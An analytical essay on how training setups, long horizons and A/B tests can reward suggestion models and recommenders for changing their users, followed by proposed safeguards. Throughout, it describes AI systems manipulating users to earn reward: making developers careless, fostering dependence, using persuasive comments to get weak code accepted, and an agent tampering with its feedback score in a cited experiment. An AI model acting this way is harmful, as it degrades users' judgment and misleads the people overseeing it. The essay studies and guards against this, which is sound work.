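Meta's experience also shows that a style can spread without earning any reward. Its engineers removed emojis from replies before scoring them, so emojis couldn't affect the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The engineers concluded that the model was copying and amplifying the style of earlier turns. A code suggestion model could amplify a style in a similar way, because accepted suggestions become part of the file it reads next.

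In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) studied a mental health chatbot called Ash in simulated conversations. Choosing replies only for how likely users were to agree with them produced 95 percent of the gain in predicted retention that came from weighing 26 signals together. Selecting for signs of approval such as agreement also made users write shorter messages, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as users revealing less about themselves. A company that rewards a model for user agreement may therefore get much of the retention it would get by rewarding retention directly, even if it never measures retention.

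In its first statement about the GPT-4o update, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A reward that covered several months would discourage flattery if users grew tired of it, but encourage it if they came to depend on it.

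## Training and model selection that score longer periods

A company can reward a suggestion model for users' later acceptances in two ways. It can credit each suggestion during training with the acceptances that follow it. Or it can leave training unchanged and choose which version to release by comparing how versions perform over weeks or months. Companies routinely make such comparisons, which can favor a model that changes its users even if nobody intended that.

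### Autocomplete as a sequence of decisions

Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, tried the first approach. In their setup, a small language model guesses the word that the user is typing. A second model, the suggestion policy, either shows the guess or waits for another letter. Reinforcement learning trains this policy to save the user time, with the following reward for each decision:

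- 0 if the policy shows nothing
- (1 − α) · length − β if the user accepts the suggestion
- −α · length − β if the user ignores it

Length is the number of letters in the suggestion, and one unit of reward is the time needed to write a letter. The reward falls by α for each letter the user reads and by β for glancing at the suggestion. Chitnis and colleagues started with estimates of 521 milliseconds to write a letter, 40 to read one and 60 for the glance, so α was about 0.08 and β about 0.12. The reward for a four-letter suggestion is then about 3.6 if the user accepts it and about −0.4 if the user ignores it.

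Planning ahead can help because the next letter carries information. Suppose that someone has typed "th" and is equally likely to want "this" or "they". The third letter will settle it. For two words of n letters that share their first m, a far-sighted policy waits at the last shared letter, while a myopic one makes a suggestion, if

(1 − β)/(n − m + 1) < α < 1/2 − β/(n − m)

The example with "this" and "they" requires α to be between about 0.3 and 0.44. At α = 0.4, guessing right away earns 0.08 on average, which is better than nothing, so the myopic policy guesses. Guessing earns a total of 0.33 if we count the chance to suggest again after a wrong guess, while waiting for the third letter and then suggesting the fourth earns 0.48.

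With a vocabulary of 500 common words, the best far-sighted and myopic policies disagreed in only about 2 percent of situations, even at the values of α where they differed most. In simulations with the original α and β, the best learned policy scored an average of 9.37 per sentence. A fixed rule that showed any guess with a probability above 0.3 scored 9.27, a difference within the margin of error. When the researchers raised α to 0.4, one algorithm did better with a discount factor of 0.99 than with 0, but it still did worse than a fixed threshold.

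Chitnis and colleagues then asked nine people to type 42 sentences with and without suggestions. A suggestion delayed the next keystroke by 9 milliseconds if it was right and 50 if it was wrong, and its length made no clear difference. These results put α near zero, far outside the range where planning ahead helps. With these delays, the fastest policy was to show every suggestion, although earlier research had found that people don't want suggestions all the time. The researchers recommend that future work aim for user satisfaction instead of speed alone.

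This training gave the policy no incentive to change its users. The simulated user accepts a suggestion exactly when it matches what they were about to write, regardless of what they have seen before. Each episode ends with the sentence, so a suggestion gets no credit for what the user accepts in later sentences. Suggestions also can't affect later acceptance by changing the text, because the user writes the same sentence whatever appears on the screen.

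Training would reward the policy for altering habits that form over months only if it used both longer episodes and real users. Longer episodes wouldn't create this incentive by themselves, because the policy still couldn't make the simulated user more accepting. Switching only to real users would create very little of it, since the policy would still get no credit for effects beyond the end of the sentence. Engineers who want to reward satisfaction might well make both changes, because one sentence is too short a time to find out whether someone likes a tool.

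### What a longer horizon changes

Carroll and colleagues (2024) consider people whose preferences change. They define a system as influencing someone if that person's preferences develop differently than they would have under an inactive policy, which does nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximizes it has this effect.

The inactive policy for a suggestion model is to never show anything. By this standard, nearly any useful suggestion model has an incentive for influence, because people who receive suggestions for a year will probably form different habits from people who receive none. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a broad definition to include side effects. The instrumental control incentive from the causal diagrams is narrower. It requires that the score depend on the change in the user, which makes it a more useful test of whether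 training rewards that change.

Their analysis of horizons applies under either definition. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. For example, if it takes 200 suggestions to make a developer careless, a model that plans only 50 suggestions ahead can't plan to do it. A longer horizon also gives the gains from influence more time to add up. The model loses reward once, in changing someone, but gains at every step afterward, so any lasting gain eventually exceeds the loss. The theorem mentioned earlier, about people who can't return to their original state of mind, depends on this.

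But a longer horizon can also discourage influence, because it counts later losses. In one of the paper's examples, a recommender can show a trusting user either clickbait or ordinary news. As in the advertising research described earlier, clickbait earns more at first and less later, so it is the best choice with a horizon of one step, while news is best with two or more. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. The confident code comment that raised acceptance by 5 points and later lowered it by 8 is a similar case.

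Changing how far ahead a recommender plans can remove one problem and introduce another. With a longer horizon, it might stop promoting clickbait but learn to encourage compulsive use.

Even a single kind of influence can become worthwhile and then stop being worthwhile as the horizon grows. In an example from the paper's appendix, leaving a person alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing them gives a reward of −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Influence is the better choice only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so an engineer who tested horizons of 5 and 20 would find no incentive to influence the person.

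### Long-term measures in one-step training

A company can end up optimizing over a long horizon without using multi-step reinforcement learning. Carroll and colleagues give the example of YouTube, which in 2016 ranked videos by how long it expected people to keep watching during the session. Each ranking was a single decision, but the measure included what people watched afterwards.

Suppose a company trains a model to predict such a measure, always shows the item with the highest prediction, and retrains the model on the results. Each new model estimates how well an item turns out when the current version makes the choices that follow. Picking the item with the best estimate improves on that version, and the next model accounts for the improvement. If the predictions are accurate enough, repeating this leads to the policy long-horizon reinforcement learning would find. Carroll and colleagues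 conclude that such a system's effective horizon is the longest among the measures it optimizes. They add that poor predictions and changing conditions could weaken the effect in practice.

An equivalent autocomplete system would predict how many suggestions a user will accept over the next three months and show whichever suggestion raises that number most. Its code might be almost identical to an ordinary acceptance filter's, except that the label would come from a different column of the log.

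The effect would be hard to detect, though. The developer in the earlier calculation sees 30 suggestions per working day and changes habits over about three months. Showing this developer a single suggestion in style 0.5 instead of 0.3 would add about 0.03 acceptances over the next three months, to a total of around 600 that would vary by about 20 through chance alone. Detecting the effect would take roughly ten million independent cases. A product as large as Tab might collect that many, although suggestions shown to the same user aren't independent.

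Delay is a harder problem for a training loop like Cursor's. Its policy gradient requires data from the current version, but with a new version every two hours, a reward that took three months to measure would arrive more than 1,000 versions late. A predictor of future acceptances would solve this by estimating the reward immediately. If a fast training loop ever optimizes for results months ahead, it will probably use such a predictor.

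### A/B tests that reward changed users

An A/B test randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a product and compares the results. When a company uses those results to choose which version to release, the test is an outer loop. Its selection is much weaker than in population-based training, but it can last long enough for users to change.

The autocomplete example shows when this matters. (The figures that follow are calculations from that invented example, and don't come from a real test.) Suppose that users have settled into style 0.3 and the company tests style 0.5 against it, assigning each user to one style for the whole test. After t periods, the new style's lead in percentage points is

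2 − 4 · 0.9ᵗ

As with the switch calculated earlier, the new style moves ahead after 7 periods, but its average over the whole test turns positive only after 17.

| Length of test | New style's lead in the last period | Average lead over the test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 periods | −0.6 points | −1.3 points |
| 10 periods | +0.5 points | −0.6 points |
| 17 periods | +1.3 points | +0.04 points |
| 30 periods | +1.8 points | +0.7 points |
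| 50 periods | +2.0 points | +1.2 points |

After ten periods, an analyst would keep the new style based on the latest figures but reject it based on the average.

Suppose the company instead randomizes requests, so every user sees both styles. If users adjust to the average style they see, which is 0.4, their readiness rises by 2 points, and both styles benefit equally. The new style stays 2 points behind however long the test runs, so the company rejects it.

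Short tests that randomize users offer less protection than the table suggests, because a company can also change the style gradually. Moving from 0.3 to 0.31 costs almost nothing in immediate acceptance, while readiness starts to rise within a period. Suppose that the company runs a series of tests lasting n periods, each comparing the current style with a slightly longer one, and lets users settle in between. If it always keeps the version with the higher average, the style will stop at about

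0.3 + 0.2 · [1 − (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/(0.1n)]

For five-period tests, that is 0.336, so a company that had rejected the jump to 0.5 would still move almost a fifth of the way there. With 30-period tests, the company would reach 0.436.

Few companies could measure such small steps reliably. In a five-period test, moving from 0.3 to 0.31 gives an average lead of 0.03 percentage points. Detecting that would take about 35 million suggestions in each group, even if every acceptance were independent. With less data, chance would decide most of these tests, and the drift would be slower and more erratic.

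### Google's long-term experiments

Hohnhold and colleagues describe two methods that Google used for search ads to separate the immediate effect of a change from its effect on users. One is the design proposed earlier for suggestion models, a long A/B test after which both groups get the same version.

That method gives no results until the test is over, which can take months. Google therefore runs a second experiment alongside the first, in which a new random set of users gets the new version each day. These people have spent nearly all their time with the old version. Comparing them with people who get the new version every day shows how users are changing while the test is still running.

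In the autocomplete example, this comparison would show that long-term users of style 0.5 accept 33 percent of suggestions and one-day users accept 29 percent, so 4 percentage points come from users becoming more accepting.

Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to Google's ads this way. In each case, people's willingness to click moved toward a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. Exponential curves with a shared rate fitted these shifts in willingness reasonably well, and readiness in the autocomplete example follows the same kind of curve.

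Long-term studies usually took about three months each, so Google built models that predict the long-term effect from short-term measures. It used the predictions to judge other experiments, so carry-over influence counted when it chose among versions of the system. In 2011, it also changed how its ad auction ranks ads, to account for the long-term effect of showing each one.

This was good for users because it favored better ads. But the same methods would favor style 0.5 if longer completions made people more willing to accept. They would also do so quickly, because a company with a good predictor can score a one-week test by its expected effect over three months. Google found the effects of user interface changes much harder to predict than those of ad quality changes, so the method may work less well for suggestion models.

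Some companies also measure the combined effect of many changes. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis explains that platforms such as Facebook run thousands of A/B tests a day and keep a holdout group of users who get none of the changes. If a company judged its autocomplete team by how much higher acceptance was among other users than in the holdout group, the outer loop would cover the entire time the holdout group had existed. The team would then get credit for habits that had taken years to form, even if every individual test were short.

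### Estimating the effect on users directly

Another approach is to estimate the part of the gradient that comes from the data changing in response to the model, which ordinary retraining leaves out, and add it back. *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions* (Zhao, 2022) summarizes the main ways to find a performatively optimal model. A developer can model how the data respond, estimate the gradient from past deployments, or explore different models as a bandit algorithm would. Exploring requires trying models from across the whole range of possible models, which is often impractical.

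The first algorithm from Izzo and colleagues estimates the missing part of the gradient by comparing recent deployments. Suppose an autocomplete company released styles 0.30 and 0.32, and readiness settled at 31.0 and 31.4 percent. Dividing the change in readiness by the change in style gives 0.004/0.02 = 0.2. A company that adds this to the part of the gradient that comes from the usual fitting, and follows the sum, will arrive at style 0.5.

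The algorithm needs at least as many past deployments as the model has weights, which seems to rule out large neural networks. But in their later paper, Izzo and colleagues point out that people usually react to something much simpler than a model's weights, such as a credit score. For a suggestion model, this feature might be the average length of completions. If engineers identify the right feature, they need to estimate only how people respond to it, and can then work out how each weight affects it, which makes the method considerably more practical.

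The later paper tests its algorithm on simulated spammers who gradually adapt their messages to a filter. The algorithm found the optimal filter in six deployments, while ordinary retraining settled at a loss about 10 percent higher. Izzo and colleagues warn that when the data come from people, optimizing this way means inducing them to behave in ways that are easy to classify, which may not be good for them.

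*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the same ideas to decisions made over many steps. It considers a policy that changes its own environment, including the rewards, and defines stable and optimal policies much as Perdomo and colleagues define stable and optimal models.

Even training with a fairly long horizon can give a suggestion model almost no credit for making users more accepting. Suppose that a company trains the model on episodes that last a day, while users' habits change over months. Each round of retraining then treats those habits as a fixed part of the environment, even though the model can plan a full day ahead.

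Most work in this area has looked for stable policies, which Chen and Huang (2025) consider second-best. Their paper, *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, presents an algorithm that finds the optimal policy with a reasonable amount of computation. The algorithm alters the policy slightly in random directions, measures how each variant performs in the environment it produces, and estimates the gradient from the differences. It is guaranteed to work only if the environment responds smoothly and the objective includes a large enough bonus for random behavior.

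Their theory assumes that the environment adjusts to each policy immediately. If users adjusted slowly, the result would depend on when the company measured acceptance. In the autocomplete example, styles 0.29 and 0.31 have the same acceptance rate just after release, so the algorithm would stay at 0.3. Once users have adjusted, the rate for 0.31 is 0.4 points higher, and the algorithm would move toward 0.5.

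Other researchers still aim for stability. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) studies systems that choose at random from a mixture of policies. Mandal proves that however abruptly the environment reacts, learning can always reach local stability, where no small adjustment to the policies would help. Full stability is sometimes impossible even with a mixture.

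### Simulated users and per-user memory

A company could also train a suggestion model on simulated users, who can go through months of use in minutes. If the simulated users never change, like those of Chitnis and colleagues, even a very long horizon gives the model no incentive to change them. But if past suggestions affect how readily they accept new ones, a long-horizon model can learn to make them more accepting before any real person uses it.

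Much then depends on whether the simulation is right. Carroll and colleagues outline a way to build it by collecting records from many people, assuming that those in the same state of mind behave and change alike, and estimating how people move from one state to another. Suggestion logs don't record users' states of mind, so the estimates could easily be wrong. For example, if a company had lengthened its completions while improving the code in them, the simulation might attribute the rise in acceptance to their length.

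Suppose readiness rises by 0.2 per unit of style in the simulation, but real users' readiness stays at 31 percent whatever they see. A long-horizon model would choose style 0.5, which gets 33 percent acceptance in the simulation but 29 percent from real users. Training would have rewarded the model for raising readiness, though it has no such effect on real users.

Per-user memory gives the model a record of what each person has accepted and rejected, but it doesn't extend the period over which suggestions earn credit. With one-step rewards, it helps the model suit each user's taste. It can also reduce the error from pooled logs if people with similar histories were shown different suggestions, because training can then compare those suggestions.

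With a long horizon, memory can create an incentive that would otherwise be absent, as in the earlier case of novices and experts who react to long completions in opposite ways. Suppose readiness rises by 0.2 per unit of style for half of users and falls by 0.2 for the other half. A model that uses one style for everybody stays at 0.3, where the first group accepts 31 percent of suggestions and the second accepts 19 percent, an average of 25 percent. A model that could tell the groups apart would use style 0.5 for the first and 0.1 for the second, and the average would rise to 27 percent.

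### Comparing the training setups

The table compares these setups with the one-step methods. "Stable" and "optimal" refer here only to users' lasting readiness to accept suggestions. A setup with a stable target may still reward the model for influencing users within the same step.

| Setup | What earns credit | Over what period | Target | Small change that would reveal the incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
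| Fine-tuning on accepted text | The suggestion's own acceptance | One suggestion | Stable | Pooling logs from long-term users of different versions |
| Filter that predicts acceptance | An accurate prediction | One suggestion | Stable | Predicting acceptances over the next few months instead |
| One-step policy gradient on live users | The suggestion's own acceptance | One suggestion | Stable | Adding credit for later acceptances |
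| One-step policy gradient with an automated grader | The grader's approval | One response | Best model for the grader | Choosing releases by long tests that randomize users |
| Credit for follow-on suggestions | The suggestion's own acceptance and the next few | Seconds or minutes | Almost stable for slow habits, closer to optimal for attention | Extending the credit to weeks |
| One-step training on pooled logs | Acceptance, including readiness built up by earlier versions | As long as people used each version | Between stable and optimal | Already revealed |
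| Reinforcement learning on unchanging simulated users | Time saved or suggestions accepted | One sentence or more | Stable and optimal are the same | Letting the users change, with episodes long enough to benefit |
| Reinforcement learning on simulated users who change | Acceptances by simulated users | One episode | Closer to optimal for those users as episodes lengthen | Already revealed |
| Long-horizon reinforcement learning on live users | Present and later acceptances | Set by the discount factor | Closer to optimal as the horizon lengthens | Already revealed |
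| One-step training on a long-term measure | The predicted long-term result | The period that the measure covers | Closer to optimal as the period lengthens | Already revealed |
| A/B test that randomizes requests | A lead over the other version among the same users | One suggestion, however long the test | Stable | Randomizing users instead |
| A/B test that randomizes users | A higher acceptance rate in one group | The length of the test | Closer to optimal as the test lengthens | Already revealed |
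| Direct estimate of the effect on users | Acceptance once users have settled | Until users settle | Optimal | Already revealed |
| Per-user memory added to one-step training | The suggestion's own acceptance | One suggestion | Stable for each user | Adding a long horizon |

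## Ways to remove or limit the incentive

Most proposed safeguards prevent a suggestion from increasing later reward by changing the user's disposition. None of them guarantees that users' dispositions stay the same, so a company would also need a way to detect changes.

### Shorter horizons

The simplest safeguard is to score each suggestion only on whether the user accepts that suggestion, as in Cursor's published example. This removes the reward for making users more likely to accept later suggestions, but the model can still be rewarded for influencing the current decision, such as by adding a confident comment that gets weak code accepted.

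A short horizon also removes the incentive to protect users' trust. In the version of the autocomplete example where long completions gradually reduce trust, one-step training never finds the shorter style (0.1) that would raise acceptance in the long run.

Large platforms have seen losses of this kind. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. Facebook switched off several quality rules for a random group of users, including one against clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above the comparison group's.

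Such reversals seem to be rare. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 percent of the time. However, the workshop participants named changes to content quality as one of the main exceptions, and changes to a suggestion model often affect content quality.

*MONA (2025)* proposes a way to keep some foresight. The model still optimizes one step at a time, but an overseer adds a bonus for actions that seem likely to help later. For example, a senior engineer might give a suggestion extra credit for being easy to maintain. The bonus depends on the overseer's opinion of the suggestion, not on what happens later. This requires an overseer with good judgment. Replacing the engineer with a predictor fitted to users' later acceptances would bring back the incentive that the short horizon had removed.

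### Randomizing requests

An A/B test can also reward a model for making users more accepting, even if training doesn't. Randomly assigning each request, instead of each user, to a version prevents this, because both versions then benefit from any such change. Context swapping relies on the same principle, though it failed to reduce the shift on Krueger's simulated news site.

Randomly assigning requests to candidate models hides the advantage a candidate gains by changing users, but it doesn't stop users from changing. If every candidate writes long completions, users will get used to long completions whichever candidate is selected.

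The method hides harm equally well. The confident comment that slowly made users warier would stay ahead throughout the test, so the company would adopt it and lose acceptance in the long run.

The company could require a new version to win a short test that randomizes requests, and then not lose a long test that randomizes users. Style 0.5 would fail the short test, and the confident comment would fail the long one. The company would still miss style 0.1 in the case where trust wears out, because that style does worse at first. A weak incentive to make users more accepting would also remain. Styles 0.29 and 0.31 are almost tied in the short test, but a sensitive enough long test would reject 0.29 more often because it leaves users slightly less ready to accept.

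### Ignoring the path through the user

A model with a short horizon can't plan for anything, including useful things like keeping a file consistent. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) instead proposes letting the model plan ahead but giving it no credit in training for gains that come from changing a protected part of the world.

A part of the environment is *delicate* if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by manipulating it on purpose, as with people's political views. A *path-specific objective* scores each action by the reward it would have earned if the delicate part had developed as it would under some default behavior.

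In their illustration, a robot's task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way around earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing in it, and the robot could push them into the river. An ordinary learner pushes them in. With a path-specific objective, the robot calculates the value of the short way as if the person were still standing there, so pushing gains nothing and it takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, though, the robot will take the short way.

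For a suggestion model, the delicate part is the user's disposition. If the default is style 0.3, readiness stays at 0.31 in the calculation whatever the model does:

score = 0.31 − 0.5(x − 0.3)²

The best style is then 0.3 for any horizon. The model could still plan for the effects of its suggestions on the file, as long as the calculation separated them from the effects on the developer.

That separation is difficult. Accepted code affects later acceptance directly, by changing what comes next in the file, and indirectly, by changing the developer's habits. To measure only the direct effect, a company would need developers with the file that one suggestion produced and the habits that a different suggestion would have produced. Farquhar and his coauthors point out that experiments alone can't identify such effects beyond a single step. Designers have to rely on a simulation or further assumptions.

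They suggest three ways to fill in the delicate part: simulate it under a trusted policy, assume a natural trend, or hold it at its starting value. A company could approximate the third by training a predictor of acceptance on new users, then freezing that predictor and using it as the reward. GitHub's automated grader is similar because its standards don't loosen as users get used to the model.

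The approach also assumes that the delicate part is *stable*, meaning it is unlikely to be harmed if nothing is trying to manipulate it. Farquhar and colleagues tested the approach on Krueger's news site. All three ways of filling in users' interests slowed the drift in those interests, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15 percent more training time. But the interests still drifted, and even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift.

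Developers' checking habits may be unstable too. A run of good suggestions could make them check less, even if the model had no incentive to cause this. Like the robot after the accident, the model could then take advantage of their carelessness, for instance by offering riskier code.

### Rating a different suggestion

A suggestion can also affect how the user judges it, for instance by putting them in a good mood just before they rate it. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) address this problem in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. The model draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other. Training then uses the rating to update only the rated action.

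Suppose a reassuring comment on the screen raises every rating a developer gives by one point. In ordinary training, suggestions with the comment get an extra point and become more common. With *decoupled approval*, the developer sees one suggestion and rates another for the same place in the code. Whether the rated suggestion contains the comment doesn't depend on whether the displayed one does, so the extra point favors neither kind.

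In symbols, let k be the suggestion the developer rates, δ(k) its honest rating, and c the distortion caused by the suggestion on the screen. The average update is

E[ (δ(k) + c) · ∇ log π(k | s) ] = E[ δ(k) · ∇ log π(k | s) ]

The distortion drops out because c is independent of k and the average of ∇ log π(k | s) is zero.

Uesato and his coauthors tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. Two movable blocks stored its feedback score, so the agent could change the score by pushing them. The researchers trained a network on the true rewards to provide the approval signal, and all approval-trained agents optimized one step at a time.

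| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, with Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, with Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, with policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, with policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a score it can't change | 6% | 14.8 |

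Most of the improvement came from switching to one-step approval. Agents trained this way didn't seek out the blocks, but they tampered when they came across them while collecting apples. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. With policy gradients, it reduced tampering to the level of an agent that couldn't affect its score by tampering, where the remaining cases were presumably accidental.

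The proof assumes that the distortion adds the same amount to every rating. A persuasive comment breaks this assumption if it is part of the suggestion that the user rates, because it then raises only that suggestion's rating. User carelessness breaks it too, because it probably raises the ratings of flawed code more than those of good code. Decoupling wouldn't reward a suggestion for making users careless, but careless users would still rate flawed code too highly.

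The method also takes a lot of labor, because ordinary logs don't include ratings of suggestions that users never saw. Developers would have to rate this extra code while trying to work. Hired reviewers could rate it instead. If they didn't use the product, it couldn't weaken their reviewing habits, but persuasive code might still fool them.

### Penalizing changes in users

A company could penalize the model for changing users instead of ignoring those changes. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed predicting, before deployment, how a recommender would change people's preferences, and penalizing changes that don't look safe.

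Their method starts with a user model, a neural network trained on 7,500 simulated users' histories of ten choices each. The network estimates a user's current preferences from the items they could choose and the ones they picked, and predicts their next choice. It also learns how preferences change, so the researchers could use it to simulate users' responses to a recommender that wasn't in the training data. They had to assume a formula for how preferences lead to choices, but the estimates stayed fairly accurate when the formula was somewhat wrong.

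The penalty needs a baseline for *safe shifts*, and the researchers used two: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The penalized recommenders maximize the sum of three scores for the same recommendations, one based on the user's preferences at the time and one on each baseline.

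| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Random-recommender preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-term, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The penalized recommenders were trained to have high sums, so it isn't surprising that theirs are the highest. The more informative result is that the penalty reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30 percent, though part of the lost engagement had come from changing the users.

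These figures come from training directly on the simulated users. The penalty still worked when the researchers trained on their learned user model instead. The learned model ranked the recommenders correctly, but it estimated a sum of 7.17 for the worst one, the unpenalized long-term recommender, when the true figure was 3.36.

The same penalty can be added to the autocomplete example. Suppose that both baselines put readiness at 0.31 and all three scores count equally. The best style is then

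0.3 + 0.2/3 ≈ 0.367

Acceptance settles at about 32.1 percent, between the stable model's 31 percent and the optimal model's 33 percent. The penalty removes two-thirds of the shift in style, and a heavier penalty would remove more.

A random baseline makes less sense for autocomplete, because random code would only lead people to ignore the tool. People who work without suggestions might be a better baseline, but a company can't observe how readily they accept suggestions without showing them some. The penalty also doesn't distinguish a developer who has stopped checking suggestions from one who has learned a library and now recognizes good code. Carroll and his coauthors accept that their method will sometimes penalize harmless changes.

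### Whose preferences should count

Judging suggestions by a user's initial preferences seems to remove any incentive to change those preferences, but it can also produce *lock-in*, in which a system holds people to views they would otherwise have outgrown. For example, a developer might start out preferring terse variable names and later come to prefer descriptive ones. A model judged by the original preference would keep suggesting terse names, and might even gain by persuading the developer to prefer them again.

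Retraining may not fix this. Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that someone a system has kept in one state of mind may express the same preferences when asked again. They also describe a man, Derek, who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his initial ambition would push him into that life and keep him in it. So a system can be rewarded for changing someone even when its objective is fixed.

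Models can also serve outdated preferences by mistake. *HorizonBench (2026)* tested 25 leading language models on long simulated histories in which users' preferences changed, and all of them sometimes answered according to a preference the user no longer held. The benchmark uses generated conversations because it is rarely clear from real ones when or why a preference changed. The same problem would make it hard for a company to separate natural changes from those its product had caused.

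Carroll and his coauthors compare eight objectives for a system whose users' preferences can change. They find that each can either permit unwanted influence or be too cautious to be useful.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | It rewards making users easier to please |
| Final reward | The user's at the end, applied to everything before | It ignores objections that the user has since lost |
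| Initial reward | The user's at the start | It can cause lock-in, or push people toward lives they will dislike |
| Natural shifts reward | The user's, as it would have developed without the system | It gives up on helping people develop better preferences, and can still permit unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each moment, but the system may not alter how preferences develop | Doing nothing may be the only option left |
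| Myopic reward | The user's at the present step only | It permits clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | That of one chosen state of mind, such as a well-informed one | Someone has to choose it, and the system may still lead people away from it |
| ParetoUD | That of every state of mind the user could reach | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

The last objective is the paper's own proposal. It requires the system to be at least as good as doing nothing, as judged by the person in every state of mind they could reach. Among the policies that meet this requirement, it picks one that can't be improved for any state of mind without making it worse for another. Completing the exact line a developer was about to type would probably qualify, but suggesting a block of code that the developer would accept when careless and reject when careful probably wouldn't.

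The paper's examples are small and invented, so they show that each objective can fail but not that it will fail in every product. In the autocomplete example, initial and myopic reward both lead the model to choose style 0.3 and give it no incentive to influence users. But the model also chooses 0.3 when a shorter style would have preserved trust. To permit influence that preserves trust and forbid influence that makes users more accepting, somebody has to decide which changes in users are good.

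### Signals closer to the benefit

Another approach is to replace acceptance with a reward that is closer to what users want. A company could check whether the suggested code is still there a week later, whether it caused bugs, or how much time it saved. If the score captured everything that mattered to users, it would be reasonable to look for the model that maximizes it.

Cursor already measures the share of its agent's code that remains in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. Heule and Katz call this the "Keep Rate" in *Continually improving our agent harness*, and Cursor uses it in A/B tests of the software around the model. Cursor also uses a language model to judge from users' replies whether they are satisfied, counting a move to the next feature as a good sign and a pasted error message as a bad one.

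Delayed measures can catch problems that acceptance misses. *Agent-Generated Code Churns Faster (2026)* studied 110,000 open-source pull requests and found that lines written by people survived at roughly twice the rate of lines written by agents. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time (2026)*, participants later changed their judgments of some of a language model's answers, though the trial had only eight participants and lasted two weeks.

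But code can also stay in a codebase because nobody looks at it. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Interesting AI coding stats from Cursor*, the share of Cursor's users who let agents commit code without a manual step rose from 10 to about 40 percent in a month. The rise coincided with the release of better models, so much of the added trust may have been warranted.

Measuring a week later also lengthens the horizon slightly. A suggestion that makes a developer less careful during that week is more likely to remain in the code, and so receives a higher reward.

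Later bug fixes are harder for the model to influence, because broken code tends to fail however accepting the user is. But fixes arrive slowly and can be hard to trace to a particular suggestion.

Time saved has a different weakness as a measure, because it also rises when developers lose skill. Suppose a task takes a developer 60 minutes alone and 40 with suggestions, a saving of 20 minutes. After a year of relying on the tool, the developer is out of practice and would need 75 minutes alone, but still needs 40 with suggestions. The measured saving has risen to 35 minutes, although the developer works no faster. A model rewarded for time saved over a long enough period would earn more reward by making people dependent on it. Comparing the time with a fixed standard, such as how long the developer took before using the tool, would remove this incentive.

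### Showing users an old model's suggestions

A company could check whether its users are changing by keeping one old version of the model and never retraining it. Each day, the software would show this version's suggestions to a small, newly chosen random group of users, so that the test itself has little effect on anyone. If people began accepting more of this version's suggestions, the cause couldn't be a change in the model. No maker of suggestion models seems to have published such a measurement, so this is only a proposal.

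In the autocomplete example, suppose that the company switches from style 0.3 to 0.5 and keeps the old model as a probe.

| Periods since the switch | Acceptance of current suggestions | Acceptance of the old model's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.0% | 31.0% |
| 5 | 30.6% | 32.6% |
| 10 | 31.6% | 33.6% |
| 20 | 32.5% | 34.5% |
| Once users have settled | 33.0% | 35.0% |

Acceptance of the old suggestions eventually rises from 31 to 35 percent, although the suggestions haven't changed. The probe also gives an early warning, since it is already up by 1.6 points after five periods, when the current model's acceptance rate is still below the company's starting rate. If the new model had been better and users hadn't changed, the current rate would have risen and the probe would have stayed flat.

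The probe wouldn't need much traffic. Detecting a rise in the acceptance rate from 31 to 32 percent takes about 34,000 suggestions in each of the two periods, if acceptances are independent. Using one in 10,000 of Tab's requests would provide about 40,000 requests a day, though not every request leads to a suggestion.

A rise in acceptance is harder to interpret, because the season, the programming languages in use and the kind of work people do can all affect it. *Novelty and Primacy (2021)*, on experiments at Microsoft, lists seasonality as a possible source of error in estimates of how users change. Familiarity may also matter. In *Tailored to you (2026)*, people rated a chatbot as more competent and useful over successive sessions in every version the researchers tested.

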